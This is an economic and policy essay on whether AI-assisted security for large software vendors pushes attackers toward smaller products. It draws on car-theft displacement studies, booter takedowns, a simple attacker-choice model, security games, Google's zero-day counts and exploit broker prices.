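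According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, every three Lojack devices installed in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that thieves did not switch to burglary. The police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, against roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. The signals also led them to workshops where gangs took the cars apart, including 53 in Los Angeles. Buyers got less than a tenth of the total benefit, and nearly all the rest went to other car owners through the fall in thefts. Because buyers get so little of the benefit, too few people buy the device.

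In Mexico, Ford paid to install Lojack in certain new models, but only in four states. The transmitter was as well hidden as in Boston, but Ford's dealers advertised the scheme heavily, so thieves knew which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to follow thefts by model, state and year.

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, offsetting roughly 18% of the reduction. Most of the displaced thefts moved to nearby states. The risk to these models rose by 156% in the nearest group of states, while the increases further away were too uncertain to count as evidence. The pattern fits a trade in parts, because a workshop that needs a door for a particular Ford cannot use one from another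 make.

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear movement of thefts to other models, but the study could not have detected it reliably. Other models in the four states accounted for 3,873 thefts a year before the programme, and the estimated change has a standard error of 236, about twice the 119 thefts that the trackers prevented. Even if all 119 had moved to other models, the increase would have been within the usual margin of error. The 18% is therefore better read as the displacement the study could detect than as the total.

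A common way to measure a programme's effect is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided it for the main results because displacement also affects the untreated group. Suppose a measure removes 100 thefts from one group and 50 of them reappear in the other. The method would add the fall of 100 to the rise of 50 and report a benefit of 150, when the true reduction is 50. Comparing attacks on software inside and outside an access programme could overstate the programme's benefit in the same way, and the error would be largest when displacement was worst.

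Gonzalez-Navarro instead compared each group of cars with its own earlier trend, and got similar results in a check that treated the most distant states as unaffected. Software probably has no equivalent of a distant state, because an attacker can reach almost any product connected to the internet.

A Dutch case resembles the split between new and old software. The European Union required electronic engine immobilisers in new cars from 1998, which left older cars without them. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard found that some theft in the Netherlands shifted to older cars, but total car theft still fell substantially. Owners who could not afford a newer car may still have been worse off.

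Access programmes for AI models look more like the Mexican scheme than the American one. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing's launch partners by name, so attackers know whose products are getting extra attention. Keeping the list secret might have helped everyone else a little, but probably not as much as hidden trackers helped other car owners. Those trackers protected other people's cars because a thief who picked the wrong one could be arrested, whereas an attacker whose automated probe reaches an updated server loses a fraction of a second and tries the next server.

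Secrecy would matter more to a group that spends months developing a single exploit, because a vendor's model might find the same flaw the week before the group plans to use it. If attackers did not know which vendors had such a model, they would have to consider that risk for every product, including those whose makers had no access. The protection would need to be common enough to worry them, but perhaps not universal. According to Gonzalez-Navarro, trackers in 2% of cars cut theft by 60% in the American study.

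### Attack services that came back

There is less evidence on displacement online, and the best of it concerns a different kind of movement. A DDoS attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks from a few dollars a month. Their customers include gamers trying to knock opponents offline and teenagers disrupting school exams.

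On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. In May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had already lost addresses in December. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the results using records of attacks, traffic to the seized sites and messages between operators and customers.

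Of the 48 booters in the first round, 25 returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 from the second round came back. Visits to the revived sites were 80 to 90% lower than before, so customers mostly did not follow them. Attacks still returned to their earlier level within about six weeks of the first round, after falling by 20 to 40%. The second round had no clear effect on the number of attacks. The fall after the first round may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

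Customers evidently found other ways to attack. About a quarter of the internet addresses that tried to visit a seized booter also tried at least one other, so many users already knew of alternatives. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery in the booters' own figures to smaller services starting up. The two largest booters survived both rounds but did not grow faster than before.

This is displacement between suppliers. Vu and colleagues did not measure whether attackers chose different victims, and attackers had little reason to, since the seizures made no victim harder to attack. The study shows how quickly online offenders can replace a tool when they still want the same result. Switching may have been unusually easy for these customers, because a new booter requires no more skill than the old one.

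Software attackers often have a fixed victim too. If a ministry's browsers become more secure, a spy who wants its email will look for another program to attack on the same network. The shift of zero-day attackers towards business equipment may partly reflect this behaviour. The ministry is still the victim, but every other customer of the newly attacked vendor is now at risk as well.

### Where software differs from cars

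Criminologists explain the limited displacement of street crime largely by how hard it is for offenders to move. Guerette points out that offenders prefer familiar places and methods, that they need time to scout new territory or learn new skills, and that rival gangs may keep them out. Some of these obstacles disappear online, where a server in another country is no harder to reach than one across the street. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) observe in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that the internet frees people from many limits of space and time.

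Changing targets takes little effort for an online attacker who runs ready-made exploits against whatever is connected to the internet. It takes much more for one who finds new flaws. Years of experience with one browser's JavaScript engine, for example, are of limited use against a Korean word processor. The attacker has to get hold of the new program, understand it, find a flaw, build a working exploit and work out who uses the product.

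"Nearby" therefore means something different for software. Ife and colleagues suggest defining places online by function and state as well as location. On that view, a browser's closest neighbours are other browsers, programs that contain the same code, and out-of-date copies of the browser. The out-of-date copies resemble the Fords in the neighbouring Mexican states, because they are the same model without the protection. Displacement is likely to reach these neighbours well before unrelated software such as a dentist's booking system. But AI shortens these distances. When a reporter with no coding experience can find a plugin flaw in six hours, attackers' unfamiliarity with obscure software protects it much less than it used to.

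An attacker with a working exploit can use it on every vulnerable copy of a program with very little extra effort, whereas a thief has to steal each car separately. One attacker who changes targets could therefore create thousands of new victims. Reuse also makes widely used products more attractive, because a single flaw exposes more victims. Whether a small product is ever worth attacking depends on how the work of finding a flaw compares with the gain from fewer victims, which is easier to judge with an explicit model of the attacker's choice.

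Protection also spreads when software repairs are copied. A repair to a shared library can protect every program that adopts the new version, whereas an immobiliser protects only the car it is in. This benefits outsiders much more directly than anything in the crime studies, as long as they update. If they don't, attackers may be able to use the repair to find the flaw in their software.

The analogy to physical crime is weakest in its assumption that an offender has to choose between targets. A thief can't steal cars in two cities at once, but a program that scans the internet for a thousand flaws can add another without dropping any. Protecting a large product doesn't free such a program to attack other targets, because it was already running every attack it could.

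Skilled people's time is scarcer than scanning capacity. A team that spends six months on a browser exploit cannot spend that time on an accounting package, so better browser defenses might lead it to attack other software instead. If capable models take over most of the team's work, it will have less need to choose between targets, and attacks that look displaced will increasingly come from teams attacking both.

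## When would an attacker switch to less protected software?

Whether a team that attacks browsers would switch to an accounting package depends on how much it expects to earn from each. A simple model of this choice shows when attackers would switch, and why a rise in attacks on small products can look the same whether or not better defences elsewhere caused it.

The model below builds on the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which argues that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker was mainly interested in how the likelihood and severity of punishment affect that choice. The model leaves punishment out because many software attackers live where the police are unlikely to reach them. For attackers who do risk arrest, the prospect of punishment would lower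 the expected gain from an attack.

### One team, one month

Suppose a criminal team has enough skilled people to search one product a month. Its choice depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a month's search produces a usable flaw, meaning one that the team can turn into an attack on real victims.
- *V* is the value of such a flaw, measured as the money the team expects to take from victims with it.
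- *c* is what the month costs. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, includes the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money, which is often the hardest part.

The expected return is *R* = *p* × *V* − *c*.

Much of what AI models report does not count as "usable". Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that turning an input that crashes a program into a reliable attack often takes much more work. A model that reports ten times as many suspected flaws may therefore raise *p* by much less than a factor of ten.

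The figures below are in thousands of dollars. They are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

| Target | *p* | *V* | *c* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major platform | 0.10 | 500 | 20 | 30 |
| Long-tail product | 0.40 | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| Major platform after defensive AI | 0.04 | 500 | 20 | 0 |

The long-tail product is four times as likely to yield a flaw, but the team starts with the platform because a flaw there is worth much more. Then the platform's vendor gets access to a restricted model and removes many of the flaws the team might have found. The return from the platform falls to zero, and the team is displaced, in the strict sense, to the long-tail product, whose code has not changed.

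The team switches to the long-tail product only if *p* falls below 0.08, the point at which both targets return 20. If defensive AI had cut *p* only to 0.09, the team would have stayed with the platform and taken a little less from its users, and long-tail users would have been unaffected. Real teams have different skills and costs, so they would switch at different points.

If we use the team's expected gross take, *p* × *V*, as a proxy for the harm it does, total harm falls by about half, from 50 to 24. Platform users lose 50 less, while long-tail users lose 24 more. But the team now exploits an average of 0.4 flaws a month instead of 0.1, so someone judging harm by a catalogue of exploited flaws would think it had risen.

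The fall in the total does not depend on these numbers. The team preferred the platform when both options were open, so its second choice must bring a smaller net return. The team's gross take must also fall, unless the second choice costs more to carry out.

But victims can lose more than a criminal takes. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, assume that the gain is usually no larger than the loss, and vandals can destroy far more than they gain. If long-tail users lost a little over twice as much per dollar taken as platform users do, total harm in the example would rise. Losses that high are conceivable for a dental practice with no backups and nobody to rebuild its systems.

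Averages also leave out how risky each option is. A team searching the platform has a 0.10 chance of success each month, so it has a 28% chance of finding nothing in a year, after spending 240. For the long-tail product, that chance is about 0.2%. Offenders in Becker's model weigh such risks, and a small gang that could not survive a bad year might choose long-tail products from the start. Better platform defences would not displace that gang, because it would already be attacking long-tail products.

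### Phishing, and attackers with AI of their own

Suppose the team could also run a phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, for an expected return of 25. At first it still prefers the platform, with its expected return of 30. Once defensive AI reduces the platform's return to zero, phishing offers a higher return than the long-tail product, so the team stops looking for software flaws. The long-tail vendor's users may receive some of the fake emails, but not because of the software they use.

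Attackers routinely use stolen credentials and phishing as well as software exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite two 2025 reports on how intruders first gained access. In Verizon's, exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 20% of breaches, stolen or abused credentials for 22% and phishing for 16%. In Mandiant's, which covers cases the firm investigated and could trace to an initial step, the shares were 33%, 16% and 14% respectively. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that attackers substitute among these routes. However, the shares don't measure what a particular team would earn by switching, and people who write browser exploits may not be good at deceiving people.

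Attackers' own AI can cause the same switch without any defensive programme. Suppose it doubles the chance of a usable flaw in the long-tail product to 0.80. The return is then 0.80 × 60 − 4 = 44, which is higher than the return from either phishing or the unprotected platform, so the team moves to the long-tail product.

This result assumes that AI helps attackers much less with the platform. If it doubled the chance there too, the platform's return would rise to 80 and the team would stay. The assumption is reasonable for code that experts have examined for decades, where the flaws that remain are harder to find, but it could fail as models improve. The comparison matters because the same observed attack can then have different causes:

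| Situation | Platform | Long-tail product | Phishing | Team's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI on either side | 30 | 20 | 25 | Platform |
| Defensive AI only | 0 | 20 | 25 | Phishing |
| Attackers' AI helps only with the long tail, no defensive AI | 30 | 44 | 25 | Long tail |
| Attackers' AI doubles both chances, no defensive AI | 80 | 44 | 25 | Platform |
| Attackers' AI doubles both chances, defensive AI cuts the platform's by 60% | 20 | 44 | 25 | Long tail |

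The long-tail vendor could not tell the third row from the last. In the third, it would have been attacked even if the restricted model had been withheld from large vendors. In the last, the defensive programme caused the move, because the team would otherwise have stayed with a platform worth 80. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how attackers would have fared against the platform without the programme, and neither attack records nor the vendor's experience contain that information.

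The value of a flaw may also change. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether hiding code makes it safer, notes that AI could make flaws cheaper to turn into attacks but could also lower their market price by increasing supply. If many teams find flaws in the same kind of small product, the 60 in the example will fall.

### What displacement requires

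The team had to choose because it could search only one product a month. If it could search any number, it would attack every product with a positive return. It would attack both the platform and the long-tail product at first, then drop the platform when defensive AI made it no longer worth attacking. Attacks on the long-tail product would stay the same.

Until recently, a shortage of skilled people kept most attackers close to the first case. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shortage limited attackers to valuable targets or generic automated attacks, and that AI agents remove the limit by working on thousands of targets at once. In the mathematical model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers already exploiting a flaw draw in others, so their number can grow until the flaw is patched. A newly attacked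 product could then gain attackers without any other product losing them.

Even so, agents do not remove every limit on attackers. Herley describes how thieves with stolen bank passwords depended on "money mules", people who receive a fraudulent transfer and send the money on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each mule could make only one or two transfers, so the thieves were limited more by recruiting mules than by stealing passwords. A ransomware gang may likewise be able to break into more companies than it can negotiate with. It would then choose the victims that pay the most per negotiation, and these are probably not a small vendor's customers. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to take over some of the negotiating work too, for example by reading a victim's files to work out what it would pay to protect.

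Displacement also requires an attacker who will accept a different victim. A criminal who wants money can attack a dental practice instead of a hotel, but a spy who wants one ministry's email has no substitute. Protecting the platform would not send this spy to the long-tail product. If the ministry uses that product and a flaw in it would open the ministry's email, the flaw is worth 500 to the spy rather than 60, and the expected return is 196, so the spy would have chosen the product from the beginning. If the ministry doesn't use it, a flaw in it is worth nothing to the spy, however secure the platform becomes.

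An intelligence agency with many targets is more likely to switch. Suppose it has 20 targets, each worth 25, and all of them use the platform but only three use the long-tail product. A flaw in the long-tail product is worth 75 and gives a return of 26, compared with 30 for the platform. The agency therefore prefers the platform, but switches to the long-tail product when the platform is protected. Its victims are still organisations it was already interested in. The product's other customers become victims only if someone else learns of the flaw.

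Ordinary customers of small vendors face more risk from criminals who attack in bulk than from those who target individual victims. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people than one who doesn't, and so needs victims of above-average value. That value has to be visible from outside and concentrated in a few people. A bank fits these criteria better than the users of a booking system do.

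To switch, attackers must also notice the protection, as car thieves did in Mexico but could not in Boston. If the team does not know that its chance on the platform has fallen to 0.04, it will keep searching there. Its gross take will be 20 instead of the 24 it would get by switching, and long-tail users will lose nothing. This is the best outcome for everyone else, because the attacker wastes its time on a well-defended product.

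A team might take a long time to discover the change from its own results. If its chance of finding a usable flaw is 10% a month, it has a 28% chance of finding none in a year. At 4% a month, that rises to 61%, so one bad year is weak evidence that anything has changed. The team would learn much sooner from a press release naming the protected vendors, or from a run of patches that removes flaws it already had in stock. Publicity could even displace attackers from a product that has not become any safer, if they believe it has.

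Finally, the long-tail product has to be the team's best remaining option. In the example, phishing was a better one, and for some people a legal job would be. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, forecasts that attackers will concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them, and will target users and their passwords where software becomes very secure. An attacker's choice between these will depend on its skills as well as on the software. Bug hunters who report flaws for a fee face a similar choice with fewer alternatives, and Mosk finds that they moved towards other vendors' code after Project Glasswing began.

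### Why so much weak software escapes attack

If attackers always went wherever defences were weakest, they would have exploited the long tail of poorly protected software years ago. Florêncio and Herley asked a similar question about people: if most internet users ignore most security advice, why do most of them come to no harm in a given year?

They answer that an attack must be profitable on average across all its targets. Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. An attacker who knew which account that was could rob it easily, but one who doesn't must also pay for the other 999,999 attempts. The careless customer is safe because few others are careless in the same way. If a hundred attackers try the same trick,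 they all reach the same account and must split the money in it.

A very small product can escape attack for the same reason. Suppose a plugin has so few users that a flaw in it is worth 3, while a month's search costs 4. The search would lose money even if it were certain to succeed, so no profit-seeking team would look at the plugin, however bad its code. Protecting the platform would not change this, because a team with no better option would do nothing rather than lose money.

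Florêncio and Herley's assumptions only partly fit software. They assume that attackers want money, do not know their victims and cannot tell in advance who will be easy to rob. But an attacker looking for a vulnerable web plugin can often identify easy targets in advance, because a scan may reveal which sites run it. Users of a desktop accounting program are harder to identify from outside.

Herley shows how strong such clues must be. If one organisation in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a clue that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest. Medical tests are rarely that good. But if AI makes each attempt so cheap that the attacker needs only one success in 1,000, the clue only has to be about ten times as common, and many victims the attacker couldn't have singled out before become worth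 attacking.

Cheaper searches also make obscure products more attractive to attackers. The search that found the WordPress flaw cost about $25 in computing, or 0.025 in the units used here. At that price, a plugin with a 0.40 chance of a flaw worth 3 has an expected return of nearly 1.2, even though it has no more users than before. A team limited to one search a month would still choose the platform, but a team that can run hundreds overnight would search both.

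When searching for vulnerabilities takes few resources, attackers can endanger many less widely used products without shifting away from other targets. Displacement is most plausible for products just valuable enough to justify attackers' time, which is still scarce.

### When one vendor's protection harms another

A single attacker's choice doesn't show how vendors respond to one another. Economists and computer scientists study this with security games, in which defenders choose their protection and an attacker reacts. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) analyses a simple game with *n* defenders, each responsible for one target. Protecting a target costs *c*, and a successful attack on it costs its defender *v*. The attacker sees how likely each target is to be protected and attacks the one with the lowest probability.

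Suppose there are ten defenders, with *v* = 5 and *c* = 1. If nobody buys protection, the attacker hits one target and the group loses 5. But any defender who protects its target slightly more than the others escapes the attack, so each has a reason to outdo the rest. The only stable outcome is that all ten protect their targets fully and spend 10 in total, twice what the attack would have cost them. This happens because each defender ignores that its protection pushes the attacker towards somebody else.

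Lou and colleagues' assumptions make displacement certain in this game. A single attacker always attacks exactly one target, values all targets equally and sees every defence. The attacker never turns to phishing or gives up, so protecting one target can only redirect the attack until every target is safe. The result shows what would follow from complete displacement, but it isn't evidence that displacement is complete in practice. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) also has the attacker choose the least protected target, but its defenders can differ over which target they would rather see attacked.

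The game also assumes that every defender can buy protection. Under restricted access, small vendors outside the programme cannot match the large vendors' protection. They would not join in the overspending, but they would be the least protected targets, so in this game the attacker would always choose one of them.

Other models reach almost the opposite conclusion because they link the defenders' risks and leave out the attacker's response. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) give the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Their model assumes the threat stays the same whatever precautions firms take, so protecting one firm can't displace risk onto others and can only help the firms connected to it.

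Protection is worth less to a firm when the firms it is connected to are unprotected. Suppose two connected firms would each lose 100 in a break-in. Each has a 20% chance of a direct break-in if it is unprotected, and a 30% chance of a break-in through the other firm if the other is unprotected. Protection costs 16 and stops only direct break-ins. If the other firm is protected, buying protection saves an expected 20 and is worthwhile. If the other firm is unprotected, it saves only 14 and is not worthwhile, because some of the losses it prevents would have happened anyway through the other firm. The stable outcomes are therefore that both firms buy protection or that neither does. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to unequal firms and gives conditions under which one firm's decision leads others to follow.

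In both kinds of model, protecting large vendors gives small ones more reason to invest in security, either because the attacker turns to them (the first kind) or because their own precautions are less likely to be wasted (the second). Neither reason helps a vendor that lacks money, staff or access to the restricted AI.

Lou and colleagues also study a version in which the attacker reacts to defences and damage can spread between targets. If the links between targets are weak, defenders tend to spend too much, as they do in the simple game, but if the links are strong, a moderate number of separate defenders can spend much too little. Large vendors' protection may therefore help or harm small vendors, depending partly on how closely their software is connected.

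### Shared components

Software products often share code. Suppose half of the long-tail product's usable flaws are in an open-source library that the platform also uses, and the platform's vendor fixes those flaws. If the long-tail vendor adopts the new version and its customers install the update, the chance of finding a usable flaw in the product falls from 0.40 to 0.20, and the return from attacking it drops from 20 to 8. If the team has no better alternative, it still switches from the protected platform to this product, but its expected take is 12 instead of 24. If phishing or another product offered a return of 20, the team would choose that instead.

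Shared code also helps attackers. Schneier expects open-source software, including libraries used in commercial products, to be the most heavily targeted, because flaws are easier to find when the source code is public. A flaw in a shared library can also work against many vendors' products, so attackers get more use from the effort of finding it. Defenders can share a discovery just as widely, but fixing a common flaw often requires every affected vendor to act, and attackers can still exploit the products of any vendor that hasn't.

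A small product can also be a way into a large, well-protected company. Zhuo and colleagues warn that attackers may enter through barely maintained components, where defenders are less likely to notice them, and then move to more sensitive systems. In the model, this raises *V*. Suppose one customer of the long-tail product is a bank, and a flaw in the product gives the team a 30% chance of reaching bank systems worth 100. The flaw's value rises from 60 to 90, and the expected return rises from 20 to 32. That is more than the team could earn from the platform even before anyone protected it.

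The extra 30 comes from the bank, so the small vendor has no direct reason to count it when deciding how much to spend on security. The bank does, and it may be cheaper for the bank to pay for an audit of the product, or to stop using it, than to keep strengthening its own systems. But it first has to know that the product is on its network. An audit would also help the vendor's other customers. If the bank just removes the product, those customers still have the same flaws, and there is one fewer large customer to demand repairs.

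## Did attackers move when browsers became harder to attack, and what do exploit prices show?

Large browser and phone vendors spent many years making their products much harder to attack, mostly without AI, by isolating risky code and installing updates automatically. A web page in a modern browser runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off process with very little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who finds a flaw in the code that displays the page needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox, and often one more to take over the operating system. Such a sequence is called an exploit chain. If protecting some products sends attackers to others, that shift should be visible in the attacks since this hardening.

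### Google's count of zero-days

Google's threat analysts count the zero-day flaws that attackers are known to have exploited each year. Charrier and colleagues divide them into flaws in business products, such as firewalls and company databases, and flaws in end-user products, such as phones, browsers and desktop operating systems.

| Exploited zero-days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
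| Business products | about 37 (37%) | 36 (46%) | 43 (48%) |
| End-user products | about 63 | 42 | 47 |
| Operating systems, including phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Phones only | 17 | 9 | 15 |

These totals change as investigators discover old attacks. Google first reported 75 zero-days for 2024, with 44% in business products, and later raised the figures to 78 and 46%. The 2025 count will probably grow too.

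Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a record low and far below their share in 2021 and 2022, and the share of business products rose. The underlying counts don't show displacement, which would mean fewer exploited flaws in end-user products and more in business products. Between 2023 and 2024, the business share rose because attackers exploited about 21 fewer flaws in end-user products, while the number in business products hardly changed. In 2025 both numbers rose.

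Over the two years, the number of end-user flaws fell by about 16 and the number of business flaws rose by about six. Even if all six came from attackers who had abandoned browsers or phones, the increase would have offset less than 40% of the decline.

Hardening a product can also raise its zero-day count, because attackers may need to chain more flaws together, and a chain of three flaws counts three times even though it is a single attack. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the 2025 increase in phone zero-days to longer chains, and part to researchers recovering whole chains where they used to find only a piece.

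### A short move, into the layer below

The clearest sign that attackers adapted is how they escaped browser sandboxes. In earlier years, some exploits broke the sandbox itself, but every escape that Google analysed from 2025 instead targeted the operating system or hardware underneath. One used a flaw in the software for Qualcomm's graphics chips, which a malicious web page could reach by sending a particular series of drawing commands. Another used the part of Android that runs apps.

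This is displacement in the strict sense, since the protected part became harder to break and the attackers targeted other parts instead. But the shift was very small. The victims were still phone users, and the new targets were components from large companies. The move probably also limited the attackers, because an exploit for one maker's graphics chip works only on devices that contain that chip.

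Google presumably counts a flaw in a graphics driver or in Android outside the browser category even when the attack begins with a web page. Some of the fall in browser flaws to a record low may therefore reflect attackers who still enter through the browser but rely more on flaws in other software.

### Why attackers like firewalls

Security and networking products made up 21 of the 43 business flaws in 2025. Many of these products are edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Attackers have good reasons to target them regardless of how secure browsers are. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* gives the example of Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets employees connect from home. It has only about 33,000 installations, but most are in companies and governments. Each device links directly to the organisation's directory of user accounts, and breaking into one gives immediate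 access to the network. The monitoring software that companies install on laptops usually doesn't run on these devices, so an intruder can stay for months.

There may also be more business software to attack. Charrier and colleagues mention the growing number of devices and applications that companies run, but a count of exploited flaws doesn't adjust for that growth. If the amount of exposed business software had grown by a fifth between 2024 and 2025, the rise from 36 exploited flaws to 43 would mean no change in the risk per product.

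Undetected attacks could bias the comparison in either direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Google thinks browser attackers have become better at hiding, which would make the fall in browser flaws look larger than it is. It also thinks its count of 14 edge-device flaws is too low, because those devices are hard to monitor.

In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. The spyware companies kept targeting phones and browsers, because that is what their customers pay for. State groups concentrated on edge devices and security products, which accounted for just over half of the zero-days attributed to them. This looks more like different groups specialising in different targets than the same attackers changing targets.

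The growth from 2024 to 2025 fits that reading. Zero-days attributed to Chinese state-linked groups rose from five to at least ten, and those attributed to criminals seeking money rose from five to nine. Both kinds of attacker already favoured business products, so their extra activity could account for all seven of the additional business flaws. Google also saw a criminal gang it calls UNC2165 use a zero-day to get into a network, which it had not seen the gang do before.

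Attribution is too incomplete to show whether attackers moved away from browsers. According to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*, Google could link fewer than half of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to any attacker. A group that had switched from Chrome to firewalls might well be responsible for some of the others.

Any attackers who left browsers seem to have moved mostly to weaker software that was still valuable and widely used, rather than to the long tail. SecurityWeek reports 25 zero-days in Microsoft's products, 11 in Google's and eight in Apple's, nearly half the total, with Cisco next. Fortinet, Ivanti and VMware are other regular targets, and some of their products are much weaker than a modern browser. Charrier and colleagues found that many flaws in security and networking products came from basic mistakes, such as failing to check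 what a user types in. Twenty vendors had one exploited zero-day each, and a few of these vendors may be small.

However, attackers may move further this time than they did when browsers improved. Back then, they could turn to other large vendors whose products had not improved. Cisco and VMware's owner, Broadcom, were among Project Glasswing's launch partners. If restricted AI makes their products harder to attack too, the next-best target could be much more obscure.

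### Signs from 2026

Google publishes its count in the spring, so there is no comparable total for 2026 yet. For Chrome alone, the fall has not obviously continued. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, Memory Corruption, Google Chrome, CVE-2026-11645* reports that Google patched the browser's fifth exploited zero-day of the year on 8 June. Fixed Intel, which reposts security news, gives eight for the whole of 2025. At that pace 2026 would end with eleven or twelve, though numbers this small can easily vary by chance. (Eight for Chrome would leave no room for any other browser within Google's figure of under 10%, so the two counts probably classify flaws differently.)

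In a case from this year, the target was software outside the big platforms. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the team behind the yearly count, found a criminal group planning to attack many victims at once with a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* adds that the flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers and let an intruder get past two-factor authentication. It was a logic error, in which the program accepted something it should have checked, and older automated tools tend to miss these. Nothing suggests that the group had previously attacked browsers, so the case fits better with AI making a new target feasible than with stronger protection pushing attackers away from an old one.

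### What sets the price of an exploit

Attack counts include only the attacks that investigators caught, but exploit prices might show what attackers want. Brokers buy exploits from the people who develop them and resell them, mostly to governments, and several have published what they will pay.

Exploits sell for more when they are scarce. In September 2019 the broker Zerodium for the first time offered more for a complete attack on an Android phone ($2.5 million) than for one on an iPhone ($2 million). Paganini (2019) quotes the explanation that Android's security was improving with every release. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) also names the release of Android 10 as a likely cause. Zerodium cut its offer for iPhone attacks that need the victim to click on something, citing market trends.

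Demand can raise the price of an exploit much further. SecurityWeek reports that in 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero increased its offers for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, citing "high demand on the market". Phones had not become a hundred times harder to break into, but the firm said its end user was a country outside NATO, and a government that cannot buy from Western brokers may have to pay much more.

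The same exploit can be worth very different amounts to buyers with different missions. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation of court records, leaks and press reports, describes how the researcher Charlie Miller sold a Linux flaw in the 2000s. One US agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on the version of Linux it cared about, then paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency offered $10,000.

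An exploit's price also depends on how long it will keep working. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, notes that faster updates from Apple and Google shortened exploits' working lives and made brokers' business riskier. Fixing flaws quickly therefore pushes prices up by making exploits scarcer, but also pushes them down by making exploits shorter-lived.

### Phones against routers

Advertised prices for phone and browser exploits have risen enormously. The table combines Zerodium's first price list, taken from the compilation, with two later lists that TrendAI recorded.

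| Complete attack on | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, last list | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because later offers often require an attack that works without a click, and Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, has different customers. Still, changes in definition alone cannot explain a fiftyfold rise for Android.

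Exploits for other software are far cheaper. On the same 2024 list, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a Cisco or Fortinet device is worth up to $100,000, and one in a home router $50,000. Flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, are listed at $250,000, and those in WordPress and the web servers Apache and Microsoft IIS at $500,000. Crowdfense names several other makers of edge devices, including Ivanti, without giving a price.

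TrendAI argues that flaws in edge devices are underpriced for the access they give, and that this is why state groups like them. As evidence, it compares Crowdfense's offers with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that TrendAI runs. Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times the prize for a phone attack but only two to five times for a home router.

"Underpriced" may be the wrong word. If flaws in these devices are easy to find, sellers will compete and the price will settle near the cost of finding another one, however much a buyer gains from it. In that case, the price is low because the devices are weak. A government could buy fifty firewall exploits for the price of one iPhone chain, which gives it a reason to switch when phones get harder to attack. But TrendAI compares categories in early 2026 and does not follow router prices over time, so its data don't show that buyers switched.

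SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* provides a small piece of evidence that demand has broadened. When Crowdfense raised its budget to $30 million in 2024, it also added business software to the products it would buy exploits for. A broker would do this if its buyers had moved from browsers to business software, or if they wanted exploits for both.

### Offers are not sales

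A broker's list price is an advertisement that may attract sellers and publicity even if the broker rarely pays it. Deals that became public were usually for less than list price. According to leaked emails from the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team, the seller of a Windows exploit asked for $150,000 and got $95,000. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploits from the company and sold them to Operation Zero for a total of $1.3 million, about $160,000 each.

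The compilation compares that average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer, but the comparison is hardly fair. The offer was for a complete attack on a phone, while the eight stolen exploits may have targeted other products or been only parts of an exploit chain. The seller was also in a poor position to bargain because the exploits were stolen.

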